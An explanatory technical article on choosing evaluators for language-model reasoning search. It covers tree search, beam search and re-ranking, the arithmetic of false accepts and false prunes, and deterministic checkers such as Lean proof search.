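# Choosing an evaluator for reasoning search: self-judgment, reward and value models, deterministic checkers and environment feedback

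## What an evaluator does in a tree search

A large language model writes its answer from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In a multi-step problem, a wrong early step usually spoils everything after it, and the model cannot go back to correct it in a single pass. Reasoning search methods give the model more than one try. A program samples several possible next steps, or several whole solutions, scores them, and uses its remaining computation on those that score well. The language model is the generator, and whatever scores its output is the evaluator, which can be anything from a line of arithmetic to a second neural network.

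The search often takes the shape of a tree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a tree whose root is the problem statement, whose edges each add one reasoning step, and whose leaves are complete solutions. A node is any partial or finished solution in the tree. Tree search requires a score at a few particular moments, and several quite different things can supply it. Many published systems train a separate reward model to score the nodes, but tree search doesn't require one.

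### A tree for four numbers

In the game of 24, the player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once, to make 24. If the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, one possible first step is 8 ÷ 8 = 1. This leaves 1, 4 and 7, which solve the puzzle as (7 − 1) × 4 = 24. Another possible first step, 8 + 8 = 16, is also correct arithmetic, but it leaves 4, 7 and 16, which cannot be combined to make 24.

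A search program with both nodes in front of it has four decisions to make, and each can use a score:

- which node to extend with further steps
- which node to drop for good
- when to stop searching
- which finished solution to submit

The same evaluator need not make all four decisions. A rough guess may be good enough for choosing what to extend, while choosing what to submit may require an exact check. The game became a common test after Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had GPT-4 propose the steps and rate each resulting set of numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". They noted that these ratings only have to be approximately helpful. Their program sampled three ratings per node and kept the five best nodes at each level. It solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote out a single chain of steps.

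### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is the most elaborate of the common procedures and relies most heavily on scores. It came out of computer Go, where a good formula for judging a half-played board had proved very hard to write. It selects a node, expands it, evaluates the result, and passes the score back up the tree, repeating these steps until time runs out.

Selection starts at the root and walks down, choosing one child at each level. The search would like to follow the child with the best average score so far, but a child with few visits may have a poor average by bad luck. The standard remedy is the upper-confidence rule that Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, carried over from the theory of slot-machine gambling in 2006. In the simple form that Winands, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, gives, the program picks the child i with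 the largest value of

v(i) + C × √( ln N / n(i) )

where v(i) is the child's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, n(i) is the number of visits to that child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C is a constant that sets how much weight to give to uncertainty. Winands offers 0.4 as an example of C.

Suppose the root of the 4, 7, 8, 8 tree has had ten visits. Three went to 8 ÷ 8, with an average score of 0.50. Seven went to 8 + 8, with an average of 0.60, because the evaluator wrongly gives good marks to a 16 that is already close to 24. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30, so the two totals are:

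- 8 ÷ 8: 0.50 + 0.4 × √(2.30 / 3) = 0.85
- 8 + 8: 0.60 + 0.4 × √(2.30 / 7) = 0.83

The search goes to 8 ÷ 8 despite its lower average. With C at zero, it would have stayed in the dead branch. Kocsis and Szepesvári write the constant differently. Their basic case corresponds to a C of about 1.41, which would have favoured the less visited child by a much wider margin.

The next step is expansion, in which the generator proposes continuations from 1, 4 and 7, including 7 − 1 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The evaluator then scores the new node. The classical method is a rollout, in which the program continues from the node to the end and uses the final result as the score. If the generator completes the puzzle ten times from 4 and 6 and reaches 24 in nine of them, the estimate is 0.9. A rollout turns any test of finished solutions into a score for unfinished ones, but it requires generating extra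 text. A model trained to predict the result gives its estimate without a rollout.

Backing up includes the 0.9 in the average of every node on the path. The root now has eleven visits, and the 8 ÷ 8 node has four, with an average of (3 × 0.50 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.60. In the next round the formula gives 0.91 to 8 ÷ 8 and 0.83 to 8 + 8, so the search stays on the good branch.

That calculation averaged the scores. Giving each node the maximum of the scores found beneath it would have put 8 ÷ 8 at 0.90 or higher straight away. A puzzle has no opponent, so one good continuation is enough, and an average lets bad continuations lower the score of a node that also has a good one. But with a maximum, a single mistaken high score can raise the score of a whole branch. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that averaging eventually reaches the right answer, because visits concentrate on the best child and the remaining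 bias shrinks roughly as log n / n. In their tests on random two-player game trees, plain sampling chose the wrong move more often with best-child updates than with averages after the same number of rounds, though the best-child version would eventually have converged. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), recommends that searches with language models back up the maximum where a pass-or-fail test is trustworthy, as in code, and the average where scores are noisy, as in much of mathematics.

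### Beam search and re-ranking

Beam search drops most of this bookkeeping. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) uses a version in which the generator samples K first steps and the program keeps the b highest-scoring. Each survivor then gets K/b continuations, and the program again keeps the best b, repeating this until the solutions are complete and submitting the one with the highest final score. The program doesn't pass scores back up the tree, so it never returns to a node that fell outside the best b at its level, regardless of later scores. Monte Carlo tree search does return to neglected nodes, because a child's uncertainty term keeps growing until the program visits it again. Beam search can still do very well with a good evaluator. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the game of 24 solved 78.7% of puzzles with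 20 nodes per step, against 11% when it wrote its most likely answer.

Re-ranking, or best-of-N, has no tree. The generator writes N finished solutions and the evaluator picks one. Only the last of the four decisions remains, and the evaluator never judges unfinished work. Re-ranking wastes computation because it completes every solution, including those that fail early. Yao and colleagues found that around 60% of GPT-4's single chains on the game of 24 had already failed after the first step. Even with perfect selection from a hundred chains per puzzle, re-ranking would have solved only 49% of the puzzles.

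How much tree search helps depends heavily on the task, however. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compared methods at roughly equal numbers of generated tokens, using a small Llama 2 model. On the game of 24, the best tree search reached 71.3%, while a vote over finished solutions, weighted by a trained model's scores, reached 50.6%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the figures were 52.5% and 52.3%. An early choice in the game of 24 can rule out every solution. Word problems seem to have fewer such traps, or at least fewer that the evaluator could spot early. Wei and colleagues recommend re-ranking or a small vote when problems are short and easy, when the evaluator tracks correctness poorly, or when checks are so expensive that little money is left for exploring.

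### The forms of evaluator and how they go wrong

Evaluators come in four forms. In self-judgment, the model that generates the candidates also scores them, using a prompt, the probabilities it assigns to its own tokens, or agreement among its samples. A reward or value model is a network trained on examples to predict whether a solution or a step is good. A deterministic checker, such as a proof checker or a fixed test suite, is a program that always returns the same verdict for the same candidate and specification. Environment feedback is the observed result of an action, such as an error message, a changed web page, or a measurement.

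The trained models differ in what they score. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, a process reward model scores each step, and a value model predicts how likely a partial solution is to end in success.

Any of these can make three kinds of mistake. A false accept passes a wrong solution. In the puzzle, 8 × (7 − 4) equals 24 but leaves one 8 unused, so a checker that tests only the total would accept it. A false reject rejects a correct finished solution. A checker that compares answers with one stored solution, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, would reject 8 × (4 − (8 − 7)), which is also correct. A false prune discards a partial solution that could still have succeeded, as when a quick judgment dismisses 1, 4 and 7 as too small to make 24.

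These mistakes have different consequences. A false accept can end the search with a wrong answer. A false reject wastes time but may do no other harm if the search finds another correct solution. A false prune is the hardest to notice, because all you can see in the search record is that no solution appeared. The arithmetic that follows shows how often each mistake can happen before search stops being worthwhile.

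Search also tends to make an evaluator's errors worse. The more candidates a program examines, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator. This is called over-optimization. Wei and colleagues report that extra search can lower accuracy when scores correlate only weakly with correctness.

### Distinctions that the word "reward" hides

The literature uses "reward" loosely, and a reader choosing an evaluator can be misled by it in several ways.

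Most exact tests apply only to finished solutions. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) lists the usual scoring rule for each kind of task. For reasoning it is a match with the known answer, for code it can be the share of tests that the complete program passes, and for web navigation it is whether the agent reached the goal. None of these rules can directly score a partial solution. The game of 24 is unusual because a short program could try every combination of 4, 7 and 16 and prove that none makes 24. Nobody has such a program for the first half of a difficult proof. A search that scores partial solutions therefore normally needs either a prediction or rollouts, even when the final check is perfect.

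Reward and value are also different quantities. In the account of Yu and colleagues, a reward looks back at the steps already taken and a value looks forward to the answer they will lead to. The step 8 + 8 = 16 shows how far apart the two can be. A process reward model that marks steps for correctness should give it full marks, and its value is zero. Formally, the value of a partial solution S to a question q is

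value(S) = P(final answer is correct | S, q)

This probability depends on which generator completes the solution. The numbers 1, 4 and 7 can make 24, but if the generator succeeds in only six attempts out of ten, the node's value for that generator is 0.6. It would be lower for a weaker generator. A model's name is a poor guide to what its scores mean partway through a search. Yu and colleagues showed that a model trained only on whether final answers were right, the usual recipe for an outcome reward model, estimates a value when it scores an unfinished solution.

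A search score guides work on one problem and, as Wei and colleagues stress, leaves the generator's weights unchanged, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning makes a lasting change to them. An evaluator's mistake during search therefore affects one answer, but the same mistake during training can affect the generator's answers to later problems. Some systems search first and then train on what they found. With one round of this, Feng and colleagues raised their model's accuracy on GSM8K without search from 41.4% to 47.9%.

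### What came over from game-playing programs

Pairing tree search with a trained evaluator comes from board games. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, judged positions with hand-written rules. AlphaZero replaced such rules with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's expected result. The estimate replaced rollouts and was good enough to make the search far more selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero did not lose a game in their 100-game match.

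AlphaZero used a single network to produce both the move probabilities and the value, so it had no separate value model. The winner of each game was determined by the rules of chess rather than by the network.

Feng and colleagues applied the design to language models in 2023. The generator replaced the move probabilities, and a value model trained on the generator's solutions scored the unfinished nodes. Where no exact test of the final answer was available, an outcome reward model replaced the rules of the game. In their experiments, they adapted the generator and the value model from separate copies of the same base model, but noted that sharing one network would save computation.

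Their results helped show the value of training an evaluator. With their fine-tuned Llama generator on the game of 24, the success rate was 64.8% with the trained value model, 21.0% with GPT-3.5, a much stronger model than Llama, prompted to judge the nodes, and 9.2% with Llama prompted to do the same. The comparison somewhat favors the trained evaluator, because it had learned from that generator's own attempts at the game, while GPT-3.5 had only a prompt. When GPT-3.5 proposed the steps instead, the trained model's lead over GPT-3.5's own judgment shrank to 19.1% against 15.5%.

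## How accurate an evaluator must be before search helps

Search can tolerate different mistakes from an evaluator that chooses among finished solutions than from one that prunes a tree. The effect of mistakes in choosing among finished solutions can be calculated exactly, and the calculation shows why extra samples can stop helping even though the generator keeps producing correct answers.

### A formula for finished solutions

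Suppose the generator writes N finished solutions to a problem, each with the same chance p of being correct. The evaluator accepts a correct solution with probability t, its true accept rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false accept rate. The program submits one of the accepted solutions at random. If there are none, it submits nothing and fails. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often this procedure succeeds. It needs two quantities:

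- a = t × p, the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted
- s = t × p + f × (1 − p), the chance that the evaluator accepts a sample at all

The evaluator rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted solution has a chance a/s of being correct, and the program picks blindly among them, so its pick has the same chance. Multiplying the two gives the success rate:

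S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S approaches a/s. This limit is the precision ceiling, and more sampling cannot raise S above it.

If a problem has p = 0.2 and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, then a is 0.18, s is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, and the ceiling is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. Ten samples give 66%, although the chance that at least one of them is correct (the coverage) is 89%. Further samples can add only three points. If the false accept rate falls to 1%, the ceiling rises to 96% and ten samples give 84%.

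| Samples | Coverage | t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | t = 0.9, f = 0.01 | t = 0.45, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% | 9% |
| 3 | 49% | 41% | 44% | 24% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 84% | 59% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 96% | 92% |

The evaluator in the last column rejects more than half of all correct solutions. It does badly with few samples, but by twenty samples it is well ahead of the first evaluator, which accepts too many wrong solutions. Sampling more can make up for false rejects but not for false accepts.

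The top row shows that filtering a single sample makes things worse, because rejecting a correct solution leaves nothing to submit. Iyengar found this with a software agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. With one attempt per issue, filtering with a language-model judge lowered the share resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

It helps to write the ceiling as odds:

odds at the ceiling = p / (1 − p) × t / f

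The first evaluator multiplies the odds of being right by nine. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, which is the 69% above. On a harder problem with p = 0.02, it turns 1 to 49 into 9 to 49, and the ceiling is only 16%. With t at 0.9, a 90% ceiling requires a false accept rate of 2.5% or less on the first problem, and about 0.2% or less on the second. No single accuracy threshold therefore works for every problem, even for plain re-ranking, because problems that are harder for the generator require a lower false accept rate.

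Language-model judges can be far from these figures. Using published verdicts from eight judges on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar calculated that a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Those rates multiply the odds of a correct answer by only 1.8, which would give a ceiling of about 31% on a problem with p = 0.2.

A program can also draw samples one at a time and stop at the first acceptance. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes 1/s samples on average. In the example, that is 3.8 samples when f is 0.1 and 5.3 when f is 0.01. The success rate equals the precision ceiling, since the program always ends with an accepted solution. The paper expresses the remaining loss through the difference t − f, which is zero for an evaluator that accepts right and wrong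 solutions equally often. The difference alone is a poor way to rank evaluators. It is 0.80 for the first evaluator in the table and 0.44 for the last, yet the last has the higher ceiling because it accepts far fewer solutions overall.

### What real samples do to the formula

The formula assumes that the N solutions are independent attempts at one problem, so the outcome and verdict for one carry no information about the others. It also requires the correct value of p for that problem.

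Using an average p can greatly overstate coverage. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Applying the formula to each problem and then averaging the results avoids this error. The evaluator's accept rates also vary across problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, forecasts that used the same judge accept rates for every question overstated the benefit of extra judging about twofold.

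Shared mistakes are harder to correct for. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted each of a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, so another judge often makes the same error. Generators' failures also overlap. Adding Gemma-7B's samples to Llama's on competition problems would have raised success by about 5 points if the two models failed independently, but it raised success by only 1.6 points.

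Duplicate answers cause a related problem. If nine of ten samples contain the same persuasive wrong answer, a consistent evaluator effectively makes one judgment about them rather than nine. Iyengar's formula does not model duplicates, which Iyengar cautions may bias its forecasts, especially when N is large.

Many systems submit the solution with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. Iyengar shows that the limit is then the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all solutions the evaluator would accept. Selection by the combined score from Weaver, a system that pools many weak evaluators, gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, which was below the result for a single judge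 call.

False accepts are more common on harder problems, so an answer found only after many attempts deserves extra suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts the generator needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution. Human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% to be false accepts for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight.

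The verifier's error rate need not have risen. A long run of failures is evidence that p is low, and when p is low, false accepts make up a larger share of accepted answers. Rao and colleagues prove that this share keeps rising if a problem that first passes on the Nth attempt has a pass rate of 1/N. They mainly studied how to choose training examples and were concerned with right answers reached through faulty reasoning as well as wrong answers, so their shares may be higher than a check of final answers alone would find. Language-model judges detected far fewer of these errors. In the hardest group, one judge put the share at 24% and another at 13%.

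### Wrongly pruned branches

A tree search asks for verdicts on unfinished solutions, and it may need many of them on the way to one answer. Suppose the path to a correct solution contains M nodes where the program asks the evaluator whether to continue, and at each one the evaluator wrongly prunes with probability α. The path survives only if it gets past all of them:

P(path survives) = (1 − α)^M

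With 20 such nodes, the path survives 36% of the time if the false-prune rate is 5%, and 12% of the time if it is 10%. For the path to survive 90% of the time, the rate must be about 0.5% over 20 nodes, or 0.1% over 100.

Missing a dead end is much less serious than wrongly pruning a branch that contains a solution, because the search only wastes time exhausting the dead branch before it turns back. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* that the risk from false prunes compounds along a path, while the extra work from missed dead ends can't exceed the total size of the dead branches.

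"False positive" refers to opposite errors in different papers. Phua and colleagues use it for a false prune, which throws away good work, because a positive verdict in their search means "backtrack". Iyengar, Mukherjee and colleagues, and Rao and colleagues all use it for a false accept, which keeps bad work. Anyone who copies a tolerable "false-positive rate" from one paper to another may guard against the wrong error.

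To measure the difference, Phua and colleagues used 3-SAT puzzles, in which a program must set variables to true or false so that every three-part condition in a list holds. Their main puzzles had 50 variables and at least one solution. They replaced the learned evaluator with an exact solver, which determines whether a partial assignment can still be extended to a solution, and then randomly flipped some of its results. The last column below gives the single-path formula's values for M = 20, their figure for the number of branch points on a path.

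| Error rate | Solved, with false prunes | Solved, with missed dead ends | Single path survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 5% | 96% | 100% | 36% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 100% | 12% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 100% | 1% |
| 30% | 17.4% | 100% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | about 0% |

The measured solve rates are far above the single-path figures because a puzzle usually has more than one route to a solution, and the search needs only one of them to survive. With R independent routes, the chance becomes

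P(at least one survives) = 1 − (1 − (1 − α)^M)^R

Phua and colleagues fitted a curve of this form closely to their results. For a rough example, with four independent routes and eight queried nodes on each, the chance that at least one route survives would be 89%, 52% and 21% at false-prune rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Real routes overlap, so the four and eight are effective numbers, not actual counts of routes and nodes in the tree. A problem with only one workable route, as some proofs may have, would lack the protection of alternative routes and fall much closer to the last column.

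The 100% figures in the column for missed dead ends hold only while the budget lasts. The same kind of search solved 50.8% of puzzles when it had no advance warning of dead ends and turned back only after hitting a contradiction. An evaluator that catches half the dead ends can therefore be very useful, provided it almost never prunes a live branch.

That combination was hard to learn. Phua and colleagues trained classifiers to spot dead ends before any contradiction appeared. At some settings the classifiers never intervened, and at others they removed so many live branches that the solve rate fell.

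Wrongly pruning a good node does more harm when the search can't return to it. Beam search permanently discards nodes that fall outside the beam, though a wider beam makes it less likely to lose a good one. A search that keeps low-scoring nodes can return to the good one later, so the same mistake only delays the search.

### Small errors in graded scores

Errors can also build up when a program uses scores without pruning, for instance by choosing each next step with a probability that depends on its estimated value. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* with a toy generator that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is correct.

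A perfect value model would steer this generator to write a and b equally often. If the model instead overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%, the generator will write a about 52.4% of the time. This bias is hard to see in 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 letters will contain about 5,238 a's, while an unbiased string would very rarely be more than 150 away from 5,000. The distance from the intended distribution grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until the two distributions barely overlap.

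Every string in this example is still correct, but the mix of outputs is worse, which matters less to someone who wants one right answer. A second example is closer to a search problem. The value model's score arrives one step late, so all the possible next steps get the same score and the guided generator does no better than the unguided one. But the late score shows whether the previous step was a mistake, which is useful only to a program that can undo a step.

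Rohatgi and colleagues built VGB, a program that at each point either adds a step or erases the last one, choosing at random with probabilities that depend on the generator and the value model. If the scores of finished solutions are exact, then in the long run VGB produces finished solutions in exactly the intended proportions, even when the scores of partial solutions are inexact. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of value errors, the results do not get worse as solutions get longer.

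In tests on balanced brackets and on generating test cases for Python programs, VGB matched the intended distribution better than simpler sampling methods did. These tasks are very different from hard mathematics, but the theory shows that an evaluator too inaccurate for a forward-only search may be good enough for one that backtracks.

### The 90% threshold of 2024

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, quantified how accurate an evaluator must be for tree search to help. Their generator was CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on code. It wrote database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset, and Python programs for 500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

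The study compared three procedures. Re-ranking chose among five sampled programs. Iterative correction had the generator revise its best program for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the score passed 0.99 or failed to improve three times in a row. Tree search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, added one clause or line at a time, completed each partial program with rollouts, and gave each step the highest score among those completions.

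First they simulated evaluators of known accuracy. Each evaluator compared a program's result with the correct one to get a true score between 0 and 1. It returned this score with a chosen probability, and otherwise returned one minus the score. On GSM8K, where the true score is always 0 or 1, setting this probability to 90% therefore gives a true accept rate of 0.9 and a false accept rate of 0.1, the same as the first evaluator in the worked example.

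Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator's simulated accuracy rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction at every setting up to 80%, then improved sharply at 90% and began to overtake them. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect. On the database tasks, all three methods needed about 80% accuracy to beat the program the generator wrote without search.

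Real evaluators fell short of this accuracy. Chen and colleagues showed each model pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, and counted how often the correct one scored higher. Guessing would get about 50%. CodeLlama-13B reached 58.2% on Spider and 49.4% on Bird, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 67.0% and 64.3%, and GPT-4-Turbo reached about 76% on both.

In half of the 50 CodeLlama mistakes examined on Bird, the model had preferred a query that would not run. Programs that failed to run were therefore scored zero, and the evaluator was shown the results of those that did run. CodeLlama's accuracy rose to 83.6% on Spider and 79.6% on Bird, and GPT-3.5's to 90.0% and 89.2%. Most of the improvement came from checking that the query ran. On GSM8K, where wrong programs usually run, GPT-3.5 improved only from 72.1% to 76.5%.

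The better evaluators raised the final scores but did not make tree search worthwhile. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For Spider and Bird, the evaluator is a CodeLlama-13B fine-tuned to judge queries, and for GSM8K it is GPT-3.5.

| Task and evaluator | No search | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, model alone | 62.3 | 61.5 | 51.7 | 56.0 |
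| Spider, model with execution results | 62.3 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Spider, perfect evaluator | 62.3 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird, model alone | 16.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Bird, model with execution results | 16.0 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Bird, perfect evaluator | 16.0 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, model alone | 39.4 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K, model with execution results | 39.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
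| GSM8K, perfect evaluator | 39.4 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

On GSM8K, tree search was so slow that it was run on only 100 of the 500 problems, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the other methods. None of its leads over re-ranking on those 100 problems was statistically significant. Across all three tasks, the only significant gains over re-ranking came with a perfect evaluator, from both tree search and iterative correction on Spider and from iterative correction on Bird.

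Tree search was also much slower. With the fine-tuned evaluator and execution results on Bird, re-ranking averaged 16 seconds per question, iterative correction 85 and tree search 266. Chen and colleagues describe tree search as at least 10–20 times slower than both alternatives, but in these timings it took about 17 times as long as re-ranking and only about three times as long as iterative correction. Adding execution results cut tree search from 385 seconds to 266 because the program could drop broken queries early.

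Re-ranking solved some problems that a more elaborate method did not. In at least half of these cases on every task, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one. On Spider, iterative correction failed on 37 such problems, and in 15 of them it had found the correct query and then replaced it with a worse one. Tree search tended to commit to a wrong partial program that had received a high score. In the remaining cases, the method stopped before it found a correct program.

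### Whether the threshold carries over

The 90% figure comes from one small generator and a search that was unusually vulnerable to false accepts. The search scored each step by its highest-scoring rollout and stopped as soon as its queue contained a complete program. If a step has five rollouts and all are wrong, an evaluator that errs 10% of the time will give at least one of them a high score 41% of the time. Averaging the rollout scores, or checking the finished program again before stopping, should make a less accurate evaluator usable.

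"Accuracy" also meant two things in that work. In the simulation, it was the chance that the evaluator returned the true score. For real models, it was the chance of ranking a correct program above a wrong one. A model that scores all programs too high can rank pairs well and still accept many wrong programs, so 90% accuracy on pairs does not show that false accepts are rare enough for a high precision ceiling.

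Current models are far stronger than CodeLlama-13B, both at generating and at judging. Even in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo ranked 93.8% of GSM8K pairs correctly without seeing any execution results, though Chen and colleagues did not run the searches with it because of the cost. A stronger generator also raises the evaluator's ceiling on a given problem. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the 69% ceiling rises to 97%. But people mostly use search on problems the generator usually fails, where p is low. Stronger generators also write wrong code that passes fixed tests more often, as Iyengar confirmed, so an evaluator's old error rates may not apply to a new generator.

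More recent experiments suggest that how much a weak evaluator lowers scores depends on the search method. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) tests a tree search that deletes over-explored openings after each completed attempt, which pushes the generator towards different plans. Every method scored substantially lower when Llama-3.1-8B's judgments of its own work replaced a specialized process reward model. The new search still had the best average, and ranked first on three of the four tasks and second on the other.

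*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) adds increasing amounts of random noise to an evaluator's scores. Accuracy generally fell as the noise grew, but the size of the drop varied by method and dataset. On SciQA, beam search lost considerably more accuracy than the paper's own method, which combines step scores with predictions of the final outcome. These results don't identify a single level of evaluator accuracy at which search starts to help.

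The choice of baseline explains some of the disagreement over whether tree search works. Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search routinely improves on a generator's single most likely answer by 10–40% in mathematics and programming, where reliable final checks exist. Once given execution results, Chen and colleagues' tree search also beat that baseline on Spider, by 67.5% to 62.3%. But re-ranking with the same evaluator reached 70.3% in a small fraction of the time.

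## Using a deterministic checker

The perfect evaluators in those experiments compared each result with the known correct answer, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. For some kinds of problem, though, a program called a deterministic checker can test an answer without knowing the correct one. A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, a test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, and a constraint solver works out whether a set of choices can still satisfy every rule. These checkers give consistent verdicts, but the verdicts can be wrong if the specification is wrong.

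*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed building planning systems around such checkers. The language model guesses plans, and external critics and verifiers check them. If the verifier is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong plan, every plan the system returns is correct, however poor the model's guesses. The model can also help experts write down the rules of the domain, or translate its plans into a form the checker can read.

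The proposal describes language models as poor planners, but the guarantee holds even if they plan well. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) applied the same arrangement to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that still wrote incoherent plans for many unsolvable problems. The results suggested that the stronger models gained more from the verifier's feedback than older ones had. But in some domains, a smaller and cheaper model in a loop with the verifier did as well or better.

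### Setting up the checker

Using a deterministic checker starts with writing a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct. In the game of 24, the specification is that the total is 24 and each number appears exactly once. For a proof, it is the theorem stated in a formal language. For a program, it is often a list of inputs and required outputs, which leaves the program's behaviour on all other inputs unspecified.

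Small choices in the program that applies the specification can cause errors. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 / (3 − 8/3), but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 8/3 and gives 23.99999999999999. A checker that tests for exactly 24 would reject this correct solution, so it should calculate with fractions. With a time limit, the same candidate may finish in time on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Limiting the number of operations instead avoids this.

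The checker also needs a rule for partial solutions, because half a program will usually fail its tests even if every line so far is right. In *CORE*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built checkers for five tasks and let them return "unknown" when a partial solution gave no basis for a verdict.

| Task | Check during the search | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems | Arithmetic in the equations; "unknown" for reasoning in words | Match with the stored answer |
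| Competition mathematics | Algebraic steps and substitutions; "unknown" if the checker cannot read them | Match with the stored answer |
| Game of 24 | Exact arithmetic and use of the numbers | Total of 24, with each number used once |
| Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle | Whether the rules allow each move | Whether the whole plan reaches the goal |
| Short Python functions | Syntax and public tests; "unknown" if an unfinished program fails | Hidden tests |

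The remaining choice is whether to run the checker during the search or only at the end. Checking during the search can remove a bad step before the generator builds on it, but it requires a check at every node instead of one for each finished solution. Checks are often fast enough to run throughout. Iyengar ran 80,403 competition programs through their tests in about an hour and a half on an eight-core laptop, or roughly 0.07 seconds per program. A test suite that must first build a large piece of software will take far longer.

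### One proof search in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A proof usually consists of tactics, commands that change the current goal. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or shows what is left to prove.

A search that Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, logged shows how this works. The problem comes from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems in formal languages. A whole number n is greater than 10 and is both a perfect square and a perfect cube, and the task is to prove that n is at least 64. The generator was Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its first proof went as follows:

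1. Assume the opposite, that n < 64. Lean accepts this, and the new goal is to find a contradiction.
2. Name the roots, so that x² = n and t³ = n. Lean accepts this too.
3. Claim that x < 8 and call an automatic arithmetic tactic to prove it. The tactic succeeds.
4. Claim that t < 4 and call the same tactic. Lean reports an error, because the tactic could not derive a contradiction from t ≥ 4.

The claim in the last step is true, since 4³ is already 64, but the tactic failed to prove it. All five of the model's initial proofs failed at this point, and with only a pass-or-fail score, each would have received zero.

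The program instead kept the accepted steps as a node and showed the generator the failed step with Lean's message. The generator then proved the claim differently. If 4 ≤ t, then 4³ ≤ t³, so n is at least 64, which contradicts the assumption. That left eight possible values for x and four for t. The only numbers below 64 that are both squares and cubes are 0 and 1, neither of which exceeds 10. Lean accepted the whole proof.

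Five attempts per theorem solved 71.7% of the 244 test theorems, and the search raised this to 86.9%. For ten of the 37 added theorems, the model did not have to write any more of the proof. The program reused the accepted parts of rejected proofs and finished them with standard tactics. GPT-6 Luna started lower, and the search raised its figure from 61.1% to 82.8%. Without Lean's error messages, the search solved four or five fewer theorems, depending on the model.

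Model calls in the search phase cost $0.77 for the whole Haiku run, and the search took an average of 187 seconds per theorem attempted. Acharya and colleagues reduced the time spent in Lean by putting all the candidates from each round in a single file, so Lean loaded its large mathematics library once per round instead of once per candidate.

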